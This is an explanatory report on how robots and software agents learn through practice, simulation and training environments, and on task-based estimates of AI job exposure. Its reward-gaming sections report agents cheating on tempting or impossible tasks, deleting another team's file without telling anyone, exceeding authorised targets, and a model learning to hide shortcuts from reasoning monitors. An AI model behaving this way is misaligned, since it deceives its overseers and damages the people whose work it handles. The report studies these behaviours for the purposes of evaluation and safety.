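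On a real robot that had to plug in a phone charger, the largest backbone succeeded in 9 of 10 trials, the 2-billion-parameter one in 4, and a version built on π0.5, which had prior training on robot data, in 8. When the testers moved the charger or the socket from its usual position, the three succeeded in 8, 5 and 7 trials out of 15 each. The π0.5 version came close to the largest model despite being much smaller. The largest model needed four high-end graphics processors to run.

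### A general model at the controls

Models not built for robots pose a more direct challenge to the data gap. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026), by a team at the robotics company Galbot, tested how well OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra can steer simulated robots. Astra received camera images, wrote target positions for the gripper as numbers, saw the result and chose again. On ten tasks, mostly picking things up and putting them in the right place, it succeeded in 49 of 50 trials, while π0.5, without training for those tasks, succeeded in 18.

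The success rate was lower on tasks that required harder handling. On ten two-armed tasks, including folding clothes and building a tower, Astra alone succeeded in 26% of trials. When π0.5 proposed the movements and Astra approved or corrected them, they succeeded in 48%, compared with about 16% for π0.5 alone in published results. Astra supplied only 14% of the movements in the combined system, so an occasional correction was often enough. With multi-fingered hands, Astra alone scored 16.6 out of 100 for partial progress, π0.5 alone scored 44.2, and the two together scored 61.6.

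These results give some support to both sides of the 2025 debate. A model with very broad knowledge can often work out what to do without specialised training, but it handles contact badly, which is where Goldberg thinks substitutes for real robot data fall short. Astra is also far too slow for most robots. One 30-second walking run took 250 requests averaging about 40 seconds each, or close to three hours, with the simulator paused while the model computed. Such delays would be acceptable when handling a real shirt, but not when a robot is losing its balance.

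Robots may also come to need less demonstration. Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* describes a robot model that succeeded in 59% of trials after seeing 3 to 12 seconds of demonstration, with no change to its parameters. A brief round of training on five minutes of data per task raised the success rate to 83%. The company describes the tasks as simple and short and the success rates as modest.

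### How a robot improves by practising

Physical Intelligence developed a method called Recap to make robots more reliable, and used it to train π*0.6, the model behind the laundry robot described earlier. It works in five steps:

1. A general model learns from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations on many robots, then from demonstrations of the particular job.
2. The robot does the job repeatedly. People record whether each attempt succeeded, and in some attempts an operator takes over to correct a mistake.
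3. A separate network, the value function, learns from all these attempts to predict how many steps remain until success.
4. A computer uses these predictions to label each recorded action as good or bad. Corrections by a person always count as good.
5. The policy trains on the recordings, good and bad, with the label as an extra input. When the robot goes to work, it receives the "good" label, so it produces the kind of action that earned that label in training.

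The labels in step 4 come from the advantage, which the previous section explained in terms of the chance of success. Recap also takes time into account by subtracting one point for each step, and it subtracts a further large penalty if the attempt fails. Suppose the value function predicts that folding a shirt will take 100 more steps, and ten steps later it predicts 70. The robot has used 10 steps and come 30 steps closer to finishing, so the advantage is +20. If a sleeve slips and the prediction rises to 130 instead, the advantage is −40. An action gets the good label if its advantage is above a threshold for the task.

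The label lets the policy learn from bad attempts without copying them. Some simpler methods throw those attempts away or give them little weight. Physical Intelligence used the same recordings to train policies with two other methods to fold T-shirts and shorts, and both policies folded far fewer items per hour than the one trained with Recap. The robot also gets faster with Recap because slow actions have low advantages. Human corrections alone are unlikely to produce this gain in speed.

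Practice more than doubled the number of successful jobs per hour for espresso and varied laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate. The robots succeeded in about 90% or more of attempts on every task except the varied laundry. On the easier laundry task, two rounds of practice, each with 300 attempts shared among four robots, raised output by 50% without human corrections. Box assembly took longer to improve. Output fell after one round of 960 attempts, then reached double the original rate after a second round.

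Practice can also correct a single recurring mistake. An earlier version of the robot often folded a shirt with the collar facing down. After two rounds of 600 attempts, it folded the shirt correctly 97% of the time, though the shirt was always an orange T-shirt in the same starting position.

People still did much of the work, judging the attempts, taking over when things went wrong and putting the objects back. The method also explores little, relying on chance variation and human corrections to find better ways of doing a job. That is reasonable when the copied policy is already fairly good, but it may not work for a job the robot can hardly begin.

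Fleets and simulators can spread or reduce this labour. In the fleet study described earlier, up to 96 robots pooled their attempts, so each could benefit from the others' mistakes. Shi and colleagues found that practice in simulation, combined with real demonstrations, raised success on a real arm by 20 to 24 percentage points. In the NVIDIA article *Practice Makes Precise*, Docca (2026) reports that simulators now help researchers teach robots to align gears and connect cables, tasks that involve the sort of contact Goldberg considers too hard to simulate. NVIDIA makes such simulators, and success in simulation does not show how often the skill transfers to a real cable.

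### What a new robot body still requires

Physical Intelligence ran its practice experiments on one type of two-armed robot, so a customer with a different arm or hand cannot assume the same model will have the same success rate.

In *The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models*, Domae, Shirai and colleagues (2026) describe an "embodiment gap" between a reusable model and working movements on a particular robot. Even "lift the cup" requires a different grasp if the hand has a different number of fingers. They divide the work of closing this gap into four stages: connecting plans to skills the robot has, matching the model's outputs to the robot's controls, getting stable contact with objects, and making sure the robot can stop safely and recover from failures.

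Xiaomi's project shows how much work can remain before a model is usable on a real robot. Hand-held grippers are attractive because the data they collect is not tied to any particular robot, yet the company still needed 7,200 hours of recordings from actual robots to put its model to use. Published success rates do not measure that effort. Two models may both reach 90% on a new arm, even if one took an afternoon to adjust and the other took months.

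Three researchers on the survey independently sorted 21 systems or groups of methods by the stage where most work remains. After settling their disagreements, they placed none of the 21 in the safety and recovery stage. Domae and colleagues conclude that stopping safely and resuming after a failure have not yet become a central research goal, not that robots have solved recovery.

The exact placements are debatable, since all three researchers initially agreed on the stage for only 10 of the 21. Each group also received only one main category, so a method could teach some recovery, as Recap does through human corrections, and still be placed in another category. But the gap matters for anyone who wants to run a robot unattended, because one that succeeds 95% of the time and jams the line the other 5% still needs someone nearby.

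### Warehouses and factories

It is hard to tell from videos and customer announcements whether a robot is in a trial or doing paid routine work. A trial shows that the robot can do a job in a real building. In paid routine work, a customer depends on the robot's output every day, and its failures cost somebody money.

Ambi's sorting machines are the clearest case of routine work by robots that learn to handle objects. According to Goldberg, they sorted more than 100 million parcels over four years and collected 22 years of robot data. That works out to about 520 parcels per hour of data. Goldberg also says that a robot drops a parcel a few times an hour, and that a person then helps out. If "a few" means three, the robots handle about 99.4% of parcels without a drop. The company uses conventional methods instead of learning for some parts of the job, such as planning the arm's path.

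Most of the experiments fall well short of that standard. The Robot Report writes that Generalist, which promotes an earlier version of its model as ready for many commercial uses, concedes that some tasks would need success rates above 99%. The human time needed per item also depends on how much the robot produces between failures. Suppose each failure takes a person two minutes to fix. A robot that fails on three of 520 parcels then needs 0.7 seconds of human time per sorted parcel. A robot that attempts ten boxes an hour and succeeds with nine needs 13 seconds per finished box, even though it needs help less often.

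Physical Intelligence's robots fall between an experiment and a product. One made espresso for 13 hours, another folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours, and others assembled boxes that a factory used for packaging. These runs show that the robots can work for hours outside a laboratory, but none of the runs lasted months.

Humanoid robots have customers too. NVIDIA's *Humanoid Robot ‘Digit’ Powered by Whole-Body Control Foundation Model* (2026) describes how Agility Robotics trained its robot Digit with NVIDIA's simulation software and deployed it at the logistics company GXO and the manufacturer Schaeffler. NVIDIA is describing its own customer here. The names of two firms do not show what share of a warehouse's labour the robots have taken over. Working that out would require knowing how many robots are at work, how many hours they run and how often people step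 in.

Goldberg expects robots to enter routine service first where the objects vary but the task and surroundings stay much the same, as in parcel sorting. He also puts driving in this group, although city streets are much less predictable than a sorting line.

### Waymo

Waymo's driverless taxis do more paid work than any robot discussed so far. Fortune reported in November 2026 that they were giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets. Remote staff still guide the cars when they encounter something unfamiliar. Goldberg has heard that Waymo, like Ambi, combines learned models with conventional engineering. Waymo's results therefore reflect the whole service, including its staff and its choice of where to drive, rather than a learned policy alone.

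Waymo analysed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have been over the same distance. Waymo knows its own crashes and mileage well, but the result also depends on its estimate of the human crash rate. That rate is hard to estimate because people do not report every minor crash and some roads are more dangerous than others.

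Even so, the estimate for human drivers would have to be very wrong to cancel out a difference of 82%. There is much less evidence on deaths. American drivers have a little over one fatal crash per 100 million miles, so 270 million miles at that rate would produce only about three, too few for a firm comparison.

On November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo's cars from freeways after several entered a stretch closed for construction and one tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions. It then paused driverless freeway rides across the country for the second time that year. Carscoops reported that by the end of the month Waymo had also issued two safety recalls, one of which had no fix yet.

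The crash figures are consistent with the ban because a count of injury crashes leaves out incidents without a collision or an injury. The cars could enter any number of closed roads without worsening their record, as long as they harmed no one. Regulators also care whether a car obeys the police and stays out of road work zones, and an average over 270 million miles gives little information about that.

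The closure also shows how a fleet differs from the same number of human drivers. People misread a road layout in different ways, but several Waymo cars, which share software, made a similar mistake in the same place. Once engineers find a fix, an update can correct the whole fleet. Until then, the company's main protection is to keep its cars off the roads where they might repeat the mistake, as it did when it paused freeway service.

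## What software agents have learned in digital environments

Developers can have a software agent practise a situation as often as necessary in copies of a program, whereas Waymo cannot close a freeway a thousand times for its cars to practise. How much this practice helps the agent depends on how closely the copies resemble real workplaces and on what their checkers reward.

### Practice in a mock customer database

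A training environment for a software agent consists of a copy of an application, a starting state, a task and a checker, which is a program that inspects the result and scores it. Tests of agents have the same parts, but their scores only measure performance.

Suppose a developer fills a copy of a customer database with 500 invented records and saves it. One episode might go like this:

1. The system restores the saved database. A customer named Dana Ruiz has two records, one with her current address and an older one with an unpaid invoice.
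2. The agent receives the task of merging her records and keeping the current address.
3. It searches for her name and gets three results, because another Dana Ruiz lives in a different city.
4. It compares the phone numbers, picks the two records that match and merges them.
5. It opens the merged record, sees that the software has kept the old address, corrects it and reports that it has finished.
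6. The checker looks for a single record with the current address and the unpaid invoice, and confirms that nothing else has changed. The reward is 1 if everything is right and 0 otherwise.

Training on many such attempts would reinforce the second look in step 5. But if the checker looked only at the address, an agent that merged the wrong Dana Ruiz into the record would also get a 1, and training would reinforce the careless merge. A checker can also be too strict. If it compares addresses letter by letter, it may reject "Mill Street" because the answer key has "Mill St".

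XLANG Lab's *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tests agents in a more realistic environment. They carry out 108 tasks on a real desktop with ordinary office, creative and scientific programs. The team also built copies of 31 web services, including email, banking and team chat. In one task, the agent must read a company's expense policy, gather receipts from email and bank records, and file a claim through a form on an old website. A new email may arrive halfway through and change what it should claim. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours.

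The checker for each task examines an average of 27 points in the final state. A program can verify most of them, but a language model determines about 12% of the total score, for example by judging whether an email suits its context.

### What the copies cost and what they leave out

People still do much of the building of such environments. For about 90% of the OSWorld 2.0 tasks, trained annotators learned the software, prepared the files and wrote the checker themselves. Language models proposed tasks much faster, but their proposals tended to have unrealistic files, steps unrelated to one another and checkers that an agent could exploit. Two more people then completed each task, and several AI agents attempted it to expose remaining flaws, such as a checker that tests only the points along a walking route and would therefore also accept a driving route.

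Long episodes are expensive to run. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 cost about $25 per task and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 about $72. At $25 each, the 100,000 episodes in the earlier calculation would cost $2.5 million, though a company training its own model would pay less than its customers do. If each episode takes 40 minutes instead of ten, 5,000 copies need more than 13 hours to run them all. Credit assignment also gets harder as episodes get longer.

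Even carefully built checkers make mistakes. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) examined 150 attempts that five tests had marked as failures and found that 15.3% of the verdicts were wrong. In 10.7% of cases the checker rejected a task the agent had completed, and in 4.7% the task itself was broken. One task was to report the battery level of a virtual computer that had no battery. The error rate ranged from none of 24 verdicts on a test that checks database records to about one in five on two tests that match answers on websites. Training agents on such verdicts would discourage correct behaviour. The audit covered only attempts marked as failures, so it does not estimate how often checkers accept wrong work.

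Copies also leave out most of the people. In OSWorld 2.0, a language model plays the user and answers questions from a short list of facts, whereas a real colleague may misremember the facts, be on holiday or disagree with the request. The data are also cleaner. Companies rarely publish complete workflows because these contain private information, so annotators prepare records whose names, dates and amounts agree unless the task requires a conflict. A real customer database may hold years of duplicates and fields that staff use for something other than what the label says.

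Logins and payments are particularly hard to practise. Live websites block automated visitors, and in one of the tests Dong and colleagues examined, agents got stuck on puzzles meant to keep bots out. XLANG Lab's *OSWorld*, the predecessor of OSWorld 2.0, has eight Google Drive tasks that may fail during set-up, and testers are allowed to leave them out. A copy of a bank's website avoids the problem, but the agent never encounters the real bank's fraud checks, and no real money is lost if it pays the wrong person. Agents used to copies may also treat a live system as another simulation, as several models did in 2026.

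### Learning an unfamiliar environment

Nobody can build a practice copy of every company's software, so agents also need to learn new environments quickly. ARC-AGI-3, a set of two-dimensional puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation, tests this ability. The games come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying actions and watching what changes on a grid. People can solve all of the games.

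ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* bases the score on how many actions an agent needs. For each level it completes, the score is

(human actions ÷ agent's actions)²

where the human figure is the median for first-time players who completed the level. An agent that takes 20 actions where the median player took 10 scores 25%. The score for a level cannot exceed 115%, and later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, an agent that solves only the first four gets at most 66.7%. Only moves in the game count as actions, so an agent can think for as long as it likes without losing points.

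An agent could therefore score 63% even if it solved every level, by using 26% more actions than the median player. Scores from different months may not be comparable. In March 2026, The Decoder described the human baseline as the second-best of ten players, which is harder to match than the median.

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose very fast. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported 7.8% for the company's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol and 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra.

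Part of the jump from 7.8% to 99.9% comes from a change of scaffold, the software that passes observations to a model, stores its history and carries out its actions. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official scaffold deleted the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages when the history grew too long. GPT-5.6 Sol could see its recent moves and brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it kept having to work out the game again. OpenAI's scaffold kept the reasoning and replaced old history with a summary, a process called compaction. These changes raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on the same games.

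ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra's best score was 62.7% with the official scaffold, at a cost of $26,098, and 99.9% with OpenAI's settings, at a cost of $18,817. With OpenAI's settings, it scored 96.7% even with reasoning effort set to "none", so a good memory helped more than extra reasoning on these games.

The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, overstates the harness's effect. With the official scaffold, the newer model scored eight times as high as the older one, and GPT-5.6 Sol remained far from 99.9% even with the better memory. The 62.7% figure is fairer for comparing models from different companies, but 99.9% better reflects what customers get, since OpenAI uses the same settings in its own products.

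Astra also learned the games with little practice. At its highest reasoning effort, it used fewer actions than the median player on 96% of levels. In a separate test where it could run code, it wrote a program to find its way through a maze, then added programs to fight guards, predict patrols, and compare its predictions with what happened on the screen. Astra was learning from its environment in the full sense, because it formed a theory of the game and used the results of its actions to correct it.

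However, ARC Prize notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and that the same action in the same situation always has the same result. Few jobs are like that. A billing clerk can learn the menus in an afternoon and still not know which customers expect a phone call before a price rise. The clerk could lose a customer by finding out through trial and error. ARC-AGI-3 shows that an agent can quickly learn how an unfamiliar, predictable program works, but that is only part of learning a job.

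### Longer computer work

The tasks in OSWorld 2.0 are closer to office work, and agents do worse on them. In the June 2026 paper, the best system, Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of tasks in full and earned 54.8% of the partial credit. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra earned 72.6% partial credit, taking about 40 minutes per task in a simulation of its speed. GPT-5.6 Sol earned 65.7% at about 75 minutes per task.

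Newer results are higher still. Snorkel AI, which helped develop the test, lists Claude Opus 5 first on its *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard, with 77.7% partial credit and 44.3% of tasks completed in full. But it also lists a run of the same model at the same effort setting that completed only 31.4%. Steel.dev, which tracks scores from many sources, lists Claude Fable 5.1 with 77.9% partial credit and 41.7% full completion, on tasks and grading that Anthropic had modified. The test also has two releases with different tasks and grading, and OpenAI used only the tasks that work offline. These differences make it impossible to rank the leading models by their scores, but full completion has clearly risen since June.

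Partial credit makes agents look closer to finishing than they are. An expense claim with the right receipts and the wrong total may earn most of the points, but the employee doesn't get the right amount. Full completion is the better measure of whether a person can hand over the task. An agent with an independent 77.7% chance of passing each checkpoint would pass all 27 about once in a thousand tries. Opus 5 finishes far more often than that because its failures are concentrated in some tasks and it gets others entirely right.

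The June paper also examined why agents fail. The agents could usually click the right buttons and write working code, but they forgot stated requirements, missed messages that arrived during the task and guessed when they should have asked. No model spent more than 7% of its effort on recovering from or repairing mistakes. Agents also did damage that the main score did not count. One published a software project with a secret access key in one of its files. Training that rewarded an agent only for getting the project online would not penalize this.

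### Reward gaming

Developers now measure reward gaming directly, often by giving agents a task with a tempting shortcut. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports results from the safety company Gray Swan, which used 25 scenarios in 11 environments. GPT-6.2 Astra gamed the task in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file another team was using, then finished without reporting it. Because the scenarios were built to tempt agents, these rates do not show how often the models cheat in ordinary use. But such a wide range means the problem depends heavily on how a developer trains its models.

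Impossible tasks are another way to test for gaming, because any apparent success must be false. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's tests, reports that Claude Mythos Preview cheated 37.5% of the time on impossible coding problems, and 20.0% of the time when instructed not to cheat. On impossible computer-use tasks, the same kind of instruction reduced Mythos Preview's rate from 13.3% to 3.8%. But the older Claude Opus 4.6 cheated more often with the instruction (31.6%) than without it (24.0%), so telling an agent not to cheat does not reliably prevent cheating.

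Gaming also makes capability harder to measure. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tested GPT-5.6 Sol on more than 100 coding tasks. The model broke rules or exploited loopholes more than any other public model METR had tested. METR wanted to estimate the model's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*, the estimate was 11 hours or far more, depending on how METR counted the attempts in which the model cheated.

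In a related test, OpenAI gave agents very hard or impossible tasks to see whether they would go beyond their authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time when run without the usual safeguards, and the later GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI was testing its own model, but Gray Swan's low figure for GPT-6.2 Astra is consistent with this result.

### What a penalty taught a Gemini model

Models that reason in writing often reveal when they are taking shortcuts. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a review from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites a finding that 72% of reward-gaming episodes included an explicit rationale in the reasoning. Google accidentally penalised a model for writing such rationales, and in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) use the case to explain why the company does not penalise what its models write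 in their reasoning.

In a small training run that was not part of any released model, a penalty intended for shortcuts accidentally affected the written reasoning too, so the model could improve its score by no longer mentioning the shortcuts. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's safety report. Words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent during training, while signs of cheating in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that went unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

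Anyone monitoring only the reasoning would have concluded that the training was working. In a comparable run, Google removed the scoring's access to the reasoning, and the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. The penalty is therefore probably what made the model stop mentioning them. Training reinforces whatever raises the score, and in this case changing the wording of the reasoning was easier than changing the behaviour.

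The same problem can arise with any sign of good work. If a checker rewards an agent for reporting that it has verified an invoice, the agent may learn to write the report without looking at the invoice. Checking the final state of the records is safer, as long as the check covers what the customer cares about. *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, a commentary on the company's safety work, reports that Anthropic paused its riskiest reinforcement learning because of what its models were learning from the data.

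Developers can't assume that written reasoning will remain a reliable warning, even if they don't interfere with it. When OpenAI asked models to evade monitoring in tests, it found Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI attributes this to Astra's greater control over what it writes and its ability to solve problems in fewer written steps.

### Learning that lasts after release

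Astra's notes and stored reasoning held what it learned in a puzzle game, and its weights stayed the same. Software agents store most of what they learn on the job this way. Suppose a billing agent learns that a customer wants a separate invoice for each building. It can save that fact in a file and look it up next month, but it loses the information if someone deletes the file.

The older method for long jobs was to summarise the agent's history repeatedly (compaction), and each summary could lose details such as why an earlier repair had failed. In Codex, OpenAI's software for programming agents, Astra can keep notes that survive when its working memory fills up, and it can search its earlier messages and test results for anything it did not write down. Selective searching also saves money, because providers charge for each token, or piece of text, that an agent uses. Strands Agents, a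 toolkit for building agents, cites research on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark in which an agent kept its history in an external log and retrieved only the relevant parts. That agent used 4.2 to 5.8 times fewer tokens than two specialised scaffolds with similar scores.

Changing the weights requires further training, which can turn experience into a skill the model uses without looking anything up. Every customer who gets the new version benefits. But training can also make the model forget things it learned earlier, and it could carry one company's habits or secrets into another company's work. Notes are easier to control because a person can read, correct or delete them. However, the agent has to find the right note and recognise when it applies, and a wrong note can mislead it for months.

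Agents have improved with experience in tests, but unevenly. Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* evaluated 12 systems on 301 tasks, arranged in six sequences so that earlier tasks could help with later ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored highest, at 0.196, with its earlier work simply left in its context. The same model scored 0.185 inside Claude Code, a full agent product, so more elaborate software brought no advantage, at least for that model. *ContinualSkillBench* used 100 connected subtasks in each of five fields. Agents generally did better when they worked through the subtasks in order, but the gain varied greatly between models and fields.

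### Does automatic checking speed up progress?

Many researchers expect AI to improve fastest on tasks where a program can check the result, because automatic checks allow unlimited practice with rewards that are easy to produce. OpenAI's results for its two models offer some support for this. The older model's scores differ across tests, so the last column below shows how much of the gap between its score and 100% the newer model closed.

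| Test | What decides the score | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Whether an attack on software works | 78.5% | 100% | 100% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Whether the answer is correct | 83.0% | 97.6% | 86% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Whether finished work passes automatic tests | 37.3% | 57.9% | 33% |
| ExploitGym | Whether an attack on software works | 30.3% | 42.4% | 17% |
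| HealthBench Professional | A language model's grading | 60.5% | 63.4% | 7% |

On OpenAI's internal design tasks, where quality is largely a matter of judgement, the score rose only from 47.4% to 50.0%. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes a programming test called MirrorCode, in which agents recreate a complex program without seeing its source code. Agents can now complete such tasks that would take people weeks.

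But automatic checking cannot fully explain the gains. ExploitBench and ExploitGym both test whether an attack works, yet Astra closed the whole gap on one and about a sixth on the other. Scores on two tests of professional work also rose unevenly, from 18.1% to 41.4% on AutomationBench and from 53.6% to 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam. The best systems on Snorkel's leaderboards pass 16.6% of tasks on a test of code changes across several files and 18.4% on one that involves updating sales records. These low scores show that checkable work can still be hard, though they don't prove that progress is slow, because designers of new tests usually pick tasks that current models fail.

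Tasks with automatic checks also tend to be easier for AI in other ways. A mathematics problem contains all the information needed to solve it, nobody changes the question halfway through, and a wrong attempt harms no one. An expense claim may be just as easy to check once someone has written the correct answer, but the agent has to work out that answer from several records and may need to ask a colleague. To separate the effect of automatic checking from the effect of these other differences, researchers would have to train agents on the same messy workflow twice, once with a reliable automatic checker and once with human judgement.

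## Estimates built from lists of tasks

Tests like OSWorld 2.0 cover only tasks for which someone has built a working environment. Researchers who want a figure for a whole economy usually rely on a cheaper method:

1. They list the tasks of each occupation, usually from O*NET.
2. People or language models read each description and rate whether AI could do the task or speed it up.
3. The researchers combine the ratings into a score for the occupation. They may count all tasks equally or give more weight to those that take more time or matter more.
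4. They combine the occupations into a national figure, weighting each by its number of workers or its total pay.

The last step alone can change the answer a good deal. Suppose a country has 1,000 office managers who earn $50,000 and have 45% of their tasks exposed, and 3,000 kennel workers who earn $30,000 and have 5% exposed. Exposure is 15% when weighted by headcount and 19% when weighted by pay, because the managers earn more. If researchers count the workers whose jobs are at least 40% exposed, the figure is 25%. Any of these could be reported as the share of work exposed to AI.

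### How 47% became 9%

The best-known early estimate rated whole occupations. In *The Future of Employment*, Frey and Osborne (2013) put 47% of US employment at high risk of computerisation. With help from machine-learning researchers, they labelled 70 occupations as automatable or not. They then trained a statistical classifier to predict the labels from job characteristics, such as a need for originality or nimble fingers, and used it to estimate the probability that each of 702 occupations was automatable. They counted everyone in an occupation as high risk if its probability was above 70%.

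Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016), in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, objected that high-risk occupations often contain many tasks that are hard to automate, and that people with the same job title do different things. They used a survey in which workers reported their own tasks, estimated how those tasks related to Frey and Osborne's scores, and calculated a separate probability of automation for each worker. They found that an average of 9% of jobs were automatable across 21 OECD countries, ranging from 6% in Korea to 12% in Austria. The US figure was also 9%.

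Much of the gap comes from scoring workers individually and then applying a cut-off. Suppose an occupation with 100,000 workers scores 71%, which is above the cut-off, so all of them count as high risk. If the workers are scored separately, half might get 60% because they deal with customers all day, and the other half 82%. The average is still 71%, but the number at high risk falls to 50,000.

The estimate also depends on where the cut-off is set. A later OECD paper, summarised by the Center for Jobs, found that 14% of jobs in 32 countries had at least a 70% chance of automation and another 32% had a chance between 50% and 70%. A cut-off of 50% would have given a headline figure of 46%, almost the same as Frey and Osborne's.

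Frey and Osborne estimated what would become technically possible to automate over roughly a decade or two. More Americans were in work in 2023 than in 2013, so the 47% would have been wrong as a forecast of imminent job losses. An estimate of what is technically possible is harder to check, and the second decade runs until 2033.

*Beyond AI Exposure* (Svanberg, Li and colleagues, 2024) provides the one direct comparison of how well the two sets of scores predicted unemployment. It repeated an earlier analysis of people's risk of claiming unemployment benefits between 2010 and 2020. Frey and Osborne's scores explained 0.1% of the variation, and those from Arntz and colleagues explained 10.7%. Both figures look low partly because the data also vary by month and state, which a fixed score for each occupation cannot explain. The gap still favours looking at what people do in their jobs.

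### The Eloundou rubric

Most current estimates use or adapt a rubric from Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*. Three of the paper's four authors worked at OpenAI. Raters imagine a worker of average skill who has a laptop, the software mentioned in the task and OpenAI's most powerful language model. The model can take in up to 2,000 words and knows nothing from the past year unless the worker supplies it. The raters then put each task into one of four classes:

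- **E0, no exposure.** The model cannot cut the time for the task by at least half at equal quality. Tasks that need a lot of human contact, such as demonstrations in person, also belong here.
- **E1, direct exposure.** The model alone can cut the time by at least half at equal quality. Examples are writing and editing text or code, translating, and summarising documents of medium length.
- **E2, exposure through added software.** The model alone may not halve the time, but it is easy to imagine software built on it that would. Examples are summarising longer documents, fetching current facts from the internet and searching an organisation's own records.
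- **E3, exposure through images.** The time would fall significantly if the worker also had a system that can view and create images, for instance to read scanned pages. The researchers merged this class with E2 in all their results.

Equal quality means the person receiving the work would not notice or care that AI had helped. Eloundou and colleagues call the 50% threshold somewhat arbitrary. They chose it because raters could apply it easily, and set it fairly high because they expected real savings to be smaller than the ratings implied.

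The classes lead to three scores for an occupation. The lowest, α, is the share of tasks in E1. The highest, ζ, is the share in E1 or E2. The main measure is in between and gives half credit to tasks that need extra software:

β = E1 + 0.5 × E2

None of the three estimates measures the share of work that AI could do alone. The rubric lists prescribing medication for allergies as an example of E2, although a doctor must still make the final decision.

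### Ten tasks at a veterinary clinic

A hypothetical office manager at a veterinary clinic illustrates how the scores work. Applying the rubric requires a judgement about each task, and other raters might reasonably disagree with some of those made here.

| Task | Class | Hours a week |
|---|---|---|
| Write routine emails to pet owners | E1 | 3 |
| Draft job adverts | E1 | 1 |
| Summarise new safety guidance for staff | E1 | 1 |
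| Compare current prices on suppliers' websites | E2 | 2 |
| Answer owners' questions from the clinic's records | E2 | 6 |
| Enter data from scanned insurance forms | E3, counted as E2 | 4 |
| Check in animals at the front desk | E0 | 9 |
| Unpack and shelve supplies | E0 | 6 |
| Train new receptionists in person | E0 | 5 |
| Clean the waiting room | E0 | 3 |

With three tasks in E1 and three in E2, α is 30%, β is 45% and ζ is 60%. Weighted by hours, the scores fall to 12.5%, 27.5% and 42.5%, because most of the exposed tasks are quick, as they were for the billing clerk. Eloundou and colleagues had no data on hours. Their main occupation scores give tasks that O*NET lists as core twice the weight of supplemental ones. If the job adverts and the safety guidance are supplemental, β falls from 45% to 39%.

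The manager's job is at least half exposed under ζ but not under β. The choice of measure also changes the estimate for the whole workforce. Eloundou and colleagues estimated that 19% of US workers had at least half their tasks exposed under β. Based on human ratings, the figure was about 3% when they counted only tasks exposed without additional software, and up to 49% when they also gave full weight to tasks that required it.

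### Who rated the tasks, and how far they agreed

The human raters were the researchers and contractors who had reviewed the output of earlier OpenAI models. They knew the models well but had little experience of most occupations. They mainly rated general work activities, usually without knowing which occupation an activity belonged to. "Execute sales or other financial transactions", for example, covers both cashing cheques at a casino counter and emailing an online customer. GPT-4 rated all 19,265 tasks, each shown with its occupation.

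On average, the human raters put 15% of tasks in E1 and 47% in E1 or E2. GPT-4's figures were 14% and 56%.

| What the raters had to decide | Agreement between humans and GPT-4 | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| E1 or not | 80.8% | 0.22 |
| E0, E1 or E2 | 65.6% | 0.59 |
| Any exposure or none | 82.1% | 0.65 |

The 80.8% agreement is only modestly above chance. Two raters who each put about 15% of tasks in E1 at random would agree about 75% of the time, because both would leave most tasks out of E1. The published figures imply that the human raters chose E1 for only about a third of the tasks that GPT-4 put there. Chance agreement on whether a task had any exposure at all would be about 50%, so the 82.1% agreement on that question is well above chance.

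GPT-4's labels were also inconsistent. When the researchers reworded its instructions slightly, it chose the same class 76% of the time. Scores for whole occupations are steadier because some of these errors cancel out in the average, but the human raters still labelled 15 occupations as fully exposed on the ζ measure, while GPT-4 labelled 86. Rankings of individual jobs by exposure are therefore less reliable than a national average.

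### The same tasks in 2026

Several abilities that required additional software in 2023, including web search and reading long documents, are now standard, so *Who Counts as Exposed?* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) updated the rubric. The new version assumes the worker has an AI agent that browses the web and uses ordinary office software through the worker's own accounts, but has no special connection to company systems. Under the updated rubric, comparing suppliers' prices at the clinic moves from E2 to E1, and β rises from 45% to 50% even though the manager's job is the same.

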